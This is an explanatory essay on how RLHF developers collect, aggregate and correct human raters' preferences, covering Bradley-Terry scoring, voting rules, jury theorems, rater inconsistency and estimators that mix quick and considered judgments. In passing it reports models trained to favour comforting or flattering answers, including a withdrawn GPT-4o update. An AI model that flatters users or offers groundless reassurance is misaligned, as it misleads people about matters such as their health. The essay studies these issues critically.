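# Immediate, Informed and Idealized Preferences: Which Rater Judgments Should AI Training Aggregate?

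## How raters' judgments are collected, combined and used in training

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a vast body of human writing. The resulting model is fluent, but it reproduces the patterns in that writing, including false and harmful ones, so developers train it further. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and developers use the comparisons to train it. Lambert's introductory textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the engineering theory of steering a system toward a goal.

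Raters are people who compare answers. Some are paid, and others are ordinary users who click on the answer they like better. Either way, the click records what the rater preferred at that moment, given what they knew. Researchers disagree about whether training should use those clicks without adjustment. A developer could instead ask raters again after they have learned more, had time to think or discussed the question, or try to estimate what they would want under ideal conditions.

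### From a click to a score

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) divides RLHF into four steps. Raters rank possible answers. When several raters judge the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and finally trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

Suppose a user writes that one calf has been swollen and sore since a long flight. Answer A says that this is a pulled muscle and will pass in a few days. Answer B correctly explains that swelling in one leg after a long flight can come from a blood clot, and says that a doctor should look at it today. A is more pleasant to read than B, but it is wrong because nobody could rule out a clot from that message. Seven out of ten raters choose A.

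To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and ties the difference between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.20 and B scores 0.35, the gap is 0.85 and the formula gives A a 70 percent chance of being chosen, which matches the seven raters in ten. Adding 5 to both scores would not change this probability, because the formula uses only the gap. During training, each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. At a gap of 0.85, the penalty is 0.36 for each of the seven choices of A and 1.20 for each of the three choices of B. The total penalty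 is lowest at this gap, so training moves the scores until they differ by 0.85.

The reward model is useful because it is a neural network that reads text, so after many thousands of comparisons it can score answers no rater has seen. In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the starting model, because otherwise training tends to find odd text that scores well without being a good answer. If raters favoured comforting answers to medical questions, the reward model will also give comforting answers higher scores on new prompts about chest pain or moles. (In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering.) Some developers use direct preference optimization, which skips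 the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Coyne's analysis also covers this method, because it learns from the same human choices.

The score leaves out a good deal. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, so it may be incorrect. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the mark to A or B before they train the reward model. The usual justification for a single number is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that preferences obeying a few axioms fit a single utility function. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course that accompanies Lambert's textbook, states that essentially none of the axioms hold for raters, whose preferences drift during labelling and depend on framing. Lambert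 adds in *The Nature of Preferences* that a reward model at best compresses many dimensions into one. The calf case has at least two, accuracy and kindness, and the 0.85 does not separate them.

The formula also treats two different groups of raters alike. In one, seven people in ten firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B. In the other, all ten are unsure, and each picks A seven times out of ten.

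### What raters see, and for how long

Published protocols resemble one another. *Command A* (2025), a report by the developer Cohere on its model of that name, describes one in which raters see a prompt and two answers from competing models, in random order. They score each answer from 1 to 5, can mark common faults, and then compare the answers on a five-point scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other. Cohere used this procedure to evaluate models, but screens for collecting training data look similar. A rater given the calf case on such a screen would read the user's message and two replies, but would not learn what happened to the leg.

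How long a rater takes to choose between answers depends mostly on how much there is to read. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) timed 32 professional raters on short conversations of three to five turns. Excluding long idle pauses, a choice took 56 to 57 seconds on average, with a median of 47 or 48. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) gave raters deliberately hard questions, a source document and two long answers, and a plain A-or-B choice took 419 seconds, about seven minutes.

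The two studies also differ on how much time it takes to ask for reasons. He and colleagues had raters watch a replay of their own session and talk through each decision, which took roughly five times as long as the decision itself. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters highlight the passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons, and the whole task took only 9 percent longer than a bare choice, probably because the raters had already done the slow work of reading carefully. So some "immediate" judgments are not especially hasty.

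Many raters judge answers without reading all of the text. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that 300 online raters had to uncover it with the mouse, and recorded which words they uncovered. Raters went back to re-read something in 54 percent of trials, but they also often decided before finishing. The words they skipped clustered toward the ends of answers, and they skipped more of the answer they went on to reject. If answer B opens with general remarks about leg pain and mentions the clot in its last sentence, some raters will have chosen A without reaching the sentence that matters. Blurring the text made reading slower and less natural, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary rating. Skimming also does not seem to have caused the raters' disagreements, since pairs who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs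 who disagreed.

Raters often disagreed with one another. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, de Langis and colleagues measured 0.25. CH-Wang and colleagues found 0.47 on a comparable measure, Fleiss's kappa. People also disagree with their own earlier judgments, which researchers call response instability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The sample was small, but because of this result the researchers tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one answer "much better".

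All these numbers come from published studies, and less is public about commercial practice. Lambert describes contracts in which data companies deliver comparisons in weekly batches, and says one of the smaller contracts costs about $500,000. He also reports that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

### Written principles and AI feedback

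Human raters no longer do all of the ranking. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from them and explains why. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude generates training data from it, including rankings of possible responses, which human raters provide in RLHF. In a separate account of its methods, Anthropic describes training Claude on documents and model answers that fit the constitution, together with varied reinforcement learning tasks.

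Paid people are still part of the process. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5 in 2026, Anthropic lists "preference selection" first among the tasks crowd workers do. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

AI feedback shifts the dispute about raters to the principles the AI applies, which someone still has to write. In the calf case, a principle against groundless reassurance determines the choice between A and B before any human or model compares them.

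### Three things a rater might be said to prefer

One of the seven raters who chose A read both answers and decided in fifty seconds. Her choice is an *immediate judgment*, which means she made it without added information, delay or discussion.

Now suppose the developer shows her a page on blood clots, gives her a night to think, or has her discuss the pair with other raters, and then asks again. She may switch to B, or she may stay with A, perhaps because she thinks B would frighten many people with ordinary muscle strains. Either answer is a *considered judgment*, because the term describes how she reached her choice and doesn't imply that the choice is right.

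Her *idealized preference* is what she would choose if she had a doctor's knowledge, no fatigue and all the time she wanted. She will never be in that position, so this preference can't be recorded. Someone has to specify the conditions and estimate what she would choose under them. Moving from her actual preference to this estimate is called *idealization*, and it matters a great deal who does this. Idealization is one way of correcting preferences before counting them, a practice some philosophers call preference laundering.

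The rater also usually doesn't have the swollen leg herself, so she is guessing what she would like to read if she did. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since people may reward answers that flatter them. A worried user has more reason than a hired rater to want A to be true, but also more to lose if it is false.

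### Combining many judgments

When several raters compare two answers, the obvious way to combine their judgments is majority rule, which selects the answer that more raters pick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry gives a strong argument for this rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule for two options that accepts every pattern of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds when voters change their minds.

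The case becomes more complicated with a third answer, C, which declines to discuss medical matters at all. Suppose five raters rank the three answers. Three put A first, B second and C last. The other two put B first, C second and A last, because they think false reassurance is worse than no help.

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats, or at least ties with, every other option head to head. Here it is A, which beats both B and C by three to two. The *Borda count* instead awards three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. B wins with 12 points, ahead of A with 11 and C with 7. (Awarding 2, 1 and 0 gives the same order.) Unlike the head-to-head contests, the Borda count reflects the fact that two raters ranked A last. But without C, A would beat B by three to two, so the result between A and B depends on whether an answer that nobody ranked first is included.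 The Condorcet method can fail to produce a winner. If one rater ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, each answer loses to one of the others.

Fitting a reward model to raters' comparisons aggregates their judgments, even if the developer never holds a vote. Suppose all five raters judge all three pairs and the developer fits one Bradley-Terry score to each answer. Because every pair gets the same number of comparisons, the scores rank the answers by total wins, which is the Borda order. B scores about 0.3 above A, so the formula predicts that 58 percent of raters will prefer B to A, although three of the five preferred A. A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, so its scores will follow the Borda order less closely. Which answers raters are shown can still affect which one training favours.

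### What a rater's judgment is for

This arithmetic doesn't explain why a developer should care what the raters think. Coyne finds three possible reasons. Researchers often mix them together in published work, but they lead to quite different ways of running the process.

Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own view to cases the designers don't have time to judge. OpenAI wrote in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A developer with this aim should hire people who are likely to judge as the designers would, and check their labels against answers the designers wrote. The InstructGPT team used 75 percent agreement with its own labels as a soft cut-off for choosing raters. If the designers think B is the better answer, the seven raters who chose A made a mistake, and overruling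 them raises no difficulty because they were only standing in for the designers.

Under *evidence*, a rater's judgment is a reason to believe something. If the judgment concerns a plain fact, Coyne would pick raters who are in a position to know and would accept agreement among them as a check. If it concerns what a community thinks, such as whether a phrase is offensive, the raters should resemble that community. Their disagreement is then part of the finding, so screening them for agreement would discard information the developer wanted. Designers cannot rationally ignore evidence, but better evidence can outweigh it, as a clinical guideline on swollen legs ought to outweigh the judgments of seven lay raters.

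Coyne places a question about medication dosage under evidence of fact because designers know no more about it than raters do. That is a reason to distrust the designers, but hardly a reason to trust whoever is rating. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if raters judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of picking the accurate answer, the majority of 101 raters will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, because reassuring answers appeal to them and they know little about clots, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time, and adding more raters will make it even less accurate.

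Under *authority*, raters help to decide how the system should behave, and their choices count because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single rater has no such standing, but a random or representative group may have it if the developer has agreed to be bound by its choices. Checking labels against the designers' answers, or dropping raters who disagree with the rest, would defeat the purpose. The designers may not set a result aside merely because they dislike it, although the raters' discretion has limits too. Coyne therefore regards authority and extension as inconsistent, because a company cannot select raters for agreeing with it and then present their choices as the public's.

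He advises using a separate process for each kind of question. Evidence should settle whether swelling in one leg can mean a clot. He would mostly leave the warmth of the reply to the designers, since it is their product. Whether an AI should advise worried people about symptoms at all looks more like a question for authority, at least if reasonable people continue to disagree about it. A single choice between A and B combines all of these judgments, so the developer cannot tell whether the seven raters who chose A believed the pulled muscle explanation or only liked the tone.

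## The view that raters' immediate judgments should count as given

The developer could count the votes in the swollen calf example, seven for A and three for B, and train on the result. This is the cheapest option, but there are better reasons to choose it.

### The case for leaving the votes alone

When a rater clicks on an answer, the developer can record who made the choice, when, and which two answers were on the screen. An outsider with that record can recount the votes, try another aggregation rule or look for mistakes. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of ratings that an AI model produced. The bug distorted the dataset so badly that the corrected ratings favoured a different answer in nearly half of the examples. People found it by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Nobody could run that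 kind of check on an idealized preference, because there is no original choice to compare the estimate with. Considered judgments also leave a record, though, so this argument counts only against estimating what raters would want and doesn't rule out asking them twice. The records are also of little use to outsiders while companies keep their comparison data private.

A democratic argument also supports this view. Officials count a citizen's ballot without first testing her on economics. If a representative group of raters has the authority that Coyne describes, the developer may not throw out seven votes because it thinks them unwise. Coyne warns that a process built around the designers' own views "risks elitism and paternalism". But he also notes that representative datasets are rare, partly because rating is expensive, so most raters can't claim this authority. Coyne's comparison is also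 with a legislature, whose members debate before they vote, so the argument shows whose judgment counts but not whether to ask for it before or after raters deliberate.

Finally, someone has to choose each correction. If the developer shows raters a page on blood clots, someone has to pick the page and decide whether to include how often a sore calf is only a strain. Dropping careless raters requires someone to decide what counts as careless. Each choice can shift the result, and the person making it may well know in which direction.

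Counting votes as given avoids these choices, but designers still select the raters, write the instructions and pick the aggregation rule. A rater may answer differently when asked "Which best fits company policy?" than when asked whether most people would find something offensive. Coyne replies that once designers have set up the process, they can in principle stay out of it. The defensible version of the view therefore requires, among other things, that designers fix the rules before seeing any votes and not change them afterwards. Designers would still have a good deal of influence, but an outsider could check whether they met this requirement.

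### When errors cancel and when they don't

Raters make mistakes, but in a large sample many of the mistakes cancel. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 makes this exact for questions that have a correct answer. If an odd number *n* of raters judge independently, and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

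Suppose three raters are each independently right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With 25 raters, the majority is right 84.6 percent of the time, the figure 1000-Word Philosophy's *Marquis de Condorcet’s Jury Theorem and Democracy* (2022) gives for a jury of that size. A developer with many mediocre raters can therefore get good answers without correcting any of them.

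The weak point is the assumption that raters' judgments are independent. Raters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because their votes have common causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) entry lists shared evidence, concepts and even noise or heat. People who rate AI answers share instructions and a screen layout, and most have only a layperson's knowledge of medicine.

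To see what this does, suppose that on three quarters of questions nothing misleads the raters, and each is right 70 percent of the time. On the remaining quarter the wrong answer is the more appealing one, as with the calf, and each rater is right only 30 percent of the time. Average accuracy is still 60 percent, but the majority does much worse:

| Number of raters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared bias on a quarter of questions |
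|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 25 | 85% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

Adding more raters will not raise the last column above 75 percent, because a very large group gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this kind, which they summarize as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

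Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, found a bias shared by visitors to compar:IA, a French government site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site chose at random between generating a new answer, which appeared gradually, and showing a stored one all at once. The researchers compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. Among votes that picked a winner, these texts won 57 percent when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared all at once. Voters also called the instant versions less complete and more often incorrect. Collecting ten times as many votes would have measured the effect of the delivery more precisely but would not have removed it.

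The theorem also applies only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. There is probably no correct answer to how warm a reply should be, so the theorem gives no reason to trust the majority on that question.

### Answers that may not be preferences at all

Developers who count votes and developers who correct them both assume that a click expresses a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often may not. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked it months apart. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work on judgment found that people often form a preference when asked for one, based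 on whatever stands out at the time. For example, they choose differently when told of a 90 percent survival rate than when told of a 10 percent death rate.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort rater responses into four categories, ordered roughly by how much they reveal about the rater's values. In each example below, one person scores the same reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

| Category | What the rater is doing | Example | What the researchers advise |
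|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answering without having a view | 10, 50 and 100 for the same polite reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forming a view on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstanding the task or not reading | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
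| Genuine preference | Reporting a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Train on it |

The researchers propose four consistency tests to tell these apart. A developer can repeat an item later, reword it, change the order of the answers, or compare a rater's responses to different items that involve the same value. None of the tests can detect when raters understand the criterion differently from each other. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may still answer consistently.

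The researchers ran the repetition test on PRISM, a dataset in which people talked with language models and scored the replies. They found 44 cases in which one person gave an identical reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

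These are shares of the inconsistent cases only, so they don't show how often raters have no view. The researchers also assigned the categories themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly care about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from that criterion.

To study rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States scored 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning. On those three, 71 percent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other and 17 percent were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

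It is hard to see what stable view that rater could have held. But a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and raters on average scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other. Some raters probably saw a real difference between asking to raise reactivity rapidly and asking to maximize power.

### What happens when inconsistent raters go

The paper's main result is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

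"Inconsistent" means something different here than in the repetition and rewording tests. The researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy or child harm. For each rater, they measured how widely her scores varied within a theme, then divided this by the variation expected from the same number of her ratings drawn at random. A low ratio means that she scores prompts on the same theme similarly. Most raters had ratios below 1, so their scores varied less within themes than they would in random groups of prompts.

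The 13-point figure (13.19 before rounding) is the gap between the mean scores of the more and less consistent halves of raters, with the more consistent half seeing more harm. If the halves are equal in size, dropping either one moves the overall mean by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

The 18.6 percent comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if the majority scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published figure looks like the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7 percent. If so, removing inconsistent raters changes the verdict on about one prompt in nine (11.3 percent) rather than the "nearly one prompt in five" the researchers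 report, though that is still enough to matter for a safety classifier.

A deeper problem with the measure is that it can make careful raters look inconsistent. Li and colleagues deliberately varied the harmfulness of their prompts by having a language model write series of them, each on one topic. A series about guns, for example, runs from the legal steps for buying one to a guide to smuggling them. A rater who gives 5 to the first prompt and 95 to the last is paying attention, but she looks less consistent than a rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions guns, because her scores vary more within the theme. Such distinctions might also explain part of the 13-point gap, since raters who draw them will give the mild prompts low scores.

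### Is removing raters already laundering?

Ghafouri and colleagues do not want to abandon RLHF. They expect raters' preferences to be stable when a comparison has a clear answer, as many do. They also accept that if a rater picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat this as a weak preference and train on it. In the Bradley-Terry formula, 75 percent corresponds to a gap of 1.10 between the two scores. But they object that the same arithmetic applies to people who have no preference, and to people whose choices depend on the wording or the order of the answers.

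People with no preference do limited damage if they click at random. Suppose 40 of 100 raters have no view about the calf, while the other 60 favour A by seven to three. A gets 42 votes from the 60 and about 20 from the 40, or about 62 in all. The gap between the scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but A still wins. The damage is greater when people without a firm view all lean the same way, as the visitors to compar:IA seem to have done.

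Wu's experiment suggests that raters can be weakly committed to their choices. He asked 50 online raters to choose between two replies and explain each choice, and in 200 trials he secretly showed them the rejected reply as the one they had picked. They missed the swap 91 percent of the time. This makes their explanations poor evidence of why they chose as they did, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong, because they made those before the swap.

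Ghafouri and colleagues could answer a charge of preference laundering by saying that removing a non-attitude doesn't launder a preference, because the rater had none. That seems right for the person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100.

It does not apply to removing raters entirely because their scores vary within a theme. That also discards their firm views on other questions, and the raters removed are more permissive on average. A developer who applied this filter would get stricter harm labels while describing the step as quality control. In effect, this would be laundering, whatever the developer intended. The philosopher David Estlund holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people excluded from a decision can object unless others establish their incompetence beyond reasonable doubt. A ratio that penalizes careful distinctions falls far short of that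 standard. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the resulting reward model.

The filter also wouldn't remove shared bias. A rater who always prefers the comforting answer can pass every consistency test, and all seven raters who chose A could pass while sharing that preference.

Narrower remedies interfere less with raters' judgments. The researchers suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, and they estimate that repeating 5 percent would add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could then discount the answers a rater reverses and keep the rest. The researchers also recommend an "unsure" or "cannot judge" button, and earlier survey research found that offering "I don't know" greatly changes the spread of answers. The button fits the democratic argument best, because it lets a rater with no view about the calf abstain, and the developer doesn't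 have to guess whether she had one.

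## The view that raters should be informed and given time before they are counted

An "unsure" button helps a rater who has no view about the calf, but not one who is sure that A is better because she has never heard that a long flight can cause a clot. On the procedural view, the developer should improve the conditions under which such raters judge, and then count whatever they say. The developer may tell her about clots or ask her again the next day, but may not overrule her if she still picks A.

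### What each improvement should fix

"Better conditions" covers at least four things, which remove different errors.

| What the rater gets | Error it should remove | In the calf case | What it can leave in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Ignorance of a relevant fact | A page on how clots form and what they feel like | Haste, and any slant in the page |
| Time | Hurry, fatigue and skimming | A second look at both answers the next morning | Ignorance |
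| Experience of consequences | Wrong guesses about how an answer will turn out | Learning, from real or simulated events, what happened to the leg | Luck |
| Discussion | Overlooking a reason that someone else noticed | Talking the pair over with the three who chose B | Mistakes the whole group shares, and pressure to agree |

A developer can easily pay for the wrong kind of help for raters. Raters who don't know about blood clots won't learn about them by sleeping on the question, and the raters in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, who already spent seven minutes on a choice, might gain little from an eighth minute. Learning how an answer turned out can mislead too. If most sore calves are only strains, most users who receive answer A will come back satisfied, even though A was bad advice for all of them.

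### From what people would want to what they do say

The philosopher Iason Gabriel describes the aim behind this view in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which compares six things an AI could be aligned with, from literal instructions to moral values. One is revealed preferences, the preferences a person's behaviour shows. Gabriel sees three problems with them. People want things that harm them, sometimes because they don't know the effects. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And people who have had little often lower their expectations, so their choices understate what they might otherwise want.

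An AI aligned with informed preferences instead "does what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". Gabriel expects this to avoid many errors caused by limited information and poor reasoning. But he adds that someone must then apply a corrective filter to people's actual preferences, and that a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. A page on clots helps mainly with misinformed preferences.

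Gabriel's "would want" describes an idealized preference. The procedural view accepts his diagnosis but has the developer inform real people and count what they then choose, so nobody has to filter their answers. (Gabriel himself settles on a different goal, fair principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.)

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values as roughly whatever makes people choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Irving and Askell expect direct questions to elicit mostly fast, intuitive judgments, which psychologists call Type 1 thinking, but they want a combination of this and slow, deliberate Type 2 thinking. Raters also have biases, lack specialist knowledge and can reason through only a limited amount at once. One could define the right answer as the one a person would give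 without these limitations, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But Irving and Askell doubt that this is well defined for actual humans, whose moral judgments are not simply those of a perfectly rational person with errors added.

They therefore call for experiments on real people. A developer could ask "A or B, in light of this argument?" instead of "A or B?", train raters to judge better, or have several raters discuss an answer. It could also look for good judges by comparing raters' verdicts with those of people who had more time. Irving and Askell warn that any such filter needs careful scrutiny for bias, and the consistency filter on the PluriHarms ratings supports their warning.

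None of this tells the developer when a rater has reflected enough. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the timing explicit in a formula for reflective endorsement:

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau)=D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T)\le\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here *τ* is the whole course of events, including what the AI did and how the person's beliefs and preferences changed. Her preferences at the final time *T* are *θ*<sub>T</sub>. *D* measures how dissatisfied she is with what happened, judged by those final preferences, and it is high if she would rather have had some readily available alternative. The designers may use an AI policy only if this dissatisfaction stays within the tolerance *ε*.

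Suppose a user received answer A and did have a clot. *D* is close to zero if *T* is the same evening, because she is relieved, but large if *T* is two weeks later, after a stay in hospital. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that endorsement depends on the chosen time and that deciding how to elicit *D* involves value judgments. They leave measuring *D* to future work, so the formula helps organize the problem, but developers can't compute it yet.

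The AI may also have shaped the preferences the user holds when she looks back. A model could satisfy the formula by persuading her to be content. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline. They also forbid it from increasing the factual errors behind her preferences. This second rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreement. That suggests the page on clots may state how often a swollen calf turns out to be a clot, but should leave the rater to decide how much needless worry one early diagnosis justifies.

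Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) offer the nearest thing to a plan for deployed systems in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for users' long-term well-being. Users who agreed would answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate the model, and would train on them only where research had validated them. Immediate preference would remain a reasonable objective for coding, summarization and retrieval. It fails, in their example, when a user keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals and the model tells her each time not to overthink it. A rater could reasonably approve each reply, but over several weeks the replies may keep her from looking honestly at her situation.

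Anderson and colleagues rank the possible training signals by cost. The cheapest is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from agreement. The next is to use a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out. The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their outcomes, such as regret or clarity. Only the last could count people's considered judgments directly, and the other two are stand-ins for them.

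One objection is that follow-ups would be sparse, noisy and biased. Defenders of follow-ups reply that the current alternative is to optimize for proxies such as engagement, which also affect people's lives and which nobody audits. That is a good argument against optimizing for engagement, but it doesn't show that follow-up answers are accurate enough to train on.

### Ten thousand quick judgments or five hundred considered ones

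Suppose a considered judgment costs 20 times as much as a quick one, so that the same money buys 10,000 quick judgments or 500 considered ones. The developer wants to know the average judgment that raters would give after consideration, for instance how strongly they prefer accurate medical answers to comforting ones. The expected squared error of an average is

$$\text{error} = b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

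where *b* is the bias shared by the judgments, *σ*² is their variance and *n* is their number. Setting the variance to 1, the considered judgments have an error of 1/500, or 0.0020, if they have no bias. The quick ones have an error of *b*² + 0.0001. The considered judgments are therefore better once *b*² exceeds 0.0019, which means a bias above about 0.044.

That bias, 0.044 standard deviations, is small. For an A-or-B vote that splits about evenly, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so the bias is about two points. On compar:IA, the way the text appeared on the screen changed an answer's win rate by 28 percentage points.

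The threshold also depends on the budget, because extra quick judgments shrink only the second term. If the choice is between 1,000 quick judgments and 50 considered ones, the considered ones are more accurate only when the bias exceeds 0.14. With 100,000 against 5,000, the threshold falls to 0.014. For a single pair of answers, which might get either 20 quick votes or one considered vote, it is 0.97, or nearly 50 points. Considered judgments are therefore usually a poor way to settle one comparison, though they are a good way to measure a tendency across a whole dataset.

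All of this assumes that considered judgments are the right target. The bias *b* is the difference between the average quick judgment and the average considered one, and the formula cannot show which one a developer should care about. A developer who wants to predict what users will like on first reading should use the quick votes, whatever they cost, because for that purpose the page on clots introduces the bias.

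### Correcting the quick votes

A developer can also combine the two kinds of judgment. It collects quick votes on everything, asks for considered judgments on a random sample of the same items, and uses the sample to measure how far judgments move:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in s}(C_i-Q_i)$$

*Q* is a quick judgment, *C* is a considered one, and *s* is the sample of *n* items that have both. Suppose raters quickly choose the comforting answer in 70 percent of 10,000 medical comparisons. In a random sample of 500 of these, they choose it in 68 percent of quick judgments and 48 percent of considered ones. The considered figure is 20 points lower, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 70 − 20 = 50 percent. The developer has discarded no votes, and an outsider with the records could repeat the calculation.

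Survey statisticians have called this the difference estimator since the 1970s. Machine learning researchers know it from *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which uses it to correct a model's predictions with a few trusted labels and acknowledges the older name. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, confirms that the two formulas are identical for averages. When *N* is much larger than *n*, the error is roughly the variance of the changes, *C* − *Q*, divided by *n*. The method therefore works best when consideration changes everyone's judgments by a similar amount, even a large one.

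Collecting both kinds of judgment costs more than collecting one, so a fair comparison holds the budget fixed. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best share of items to send to the expensive rater:

$$p=\sqrt{\frac{c_Q}{c_C}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

Here *c*<sub>Q</sub> and *c*<sub>C</sub> are the costs of a quick and a considered judgment, *M* is the average squared difference between the two on the same item, and *V* is the variance of the considered judgments. If *c*<sub>Q</sub> = 1, *c*<sub>C</sub> = 20, *V* = 1 and *M* = 0.4, the share is 18 percent. The old budget then pays for about 2,150 quick judgments and 390 considered ones, and the error is 0.0013, about a third less than with 500 considered judgments alone.

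When votes split evenly, *M* = 0.4 means that one vote in ten changes after consideration. Quick votes stop helping once *M* exceeds 20/21 of *V*, which for an even split means that about 24 percent of votes change. Raters may reach that limit. The ten people in the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment reversed 32 percent of their choices without any new information. A refined version of the estimator gives quick votes less weight when they predict considered ones poorly. But if 32 percent changed, even unlimited free quick votes would reduce the error by only about 13 percent.

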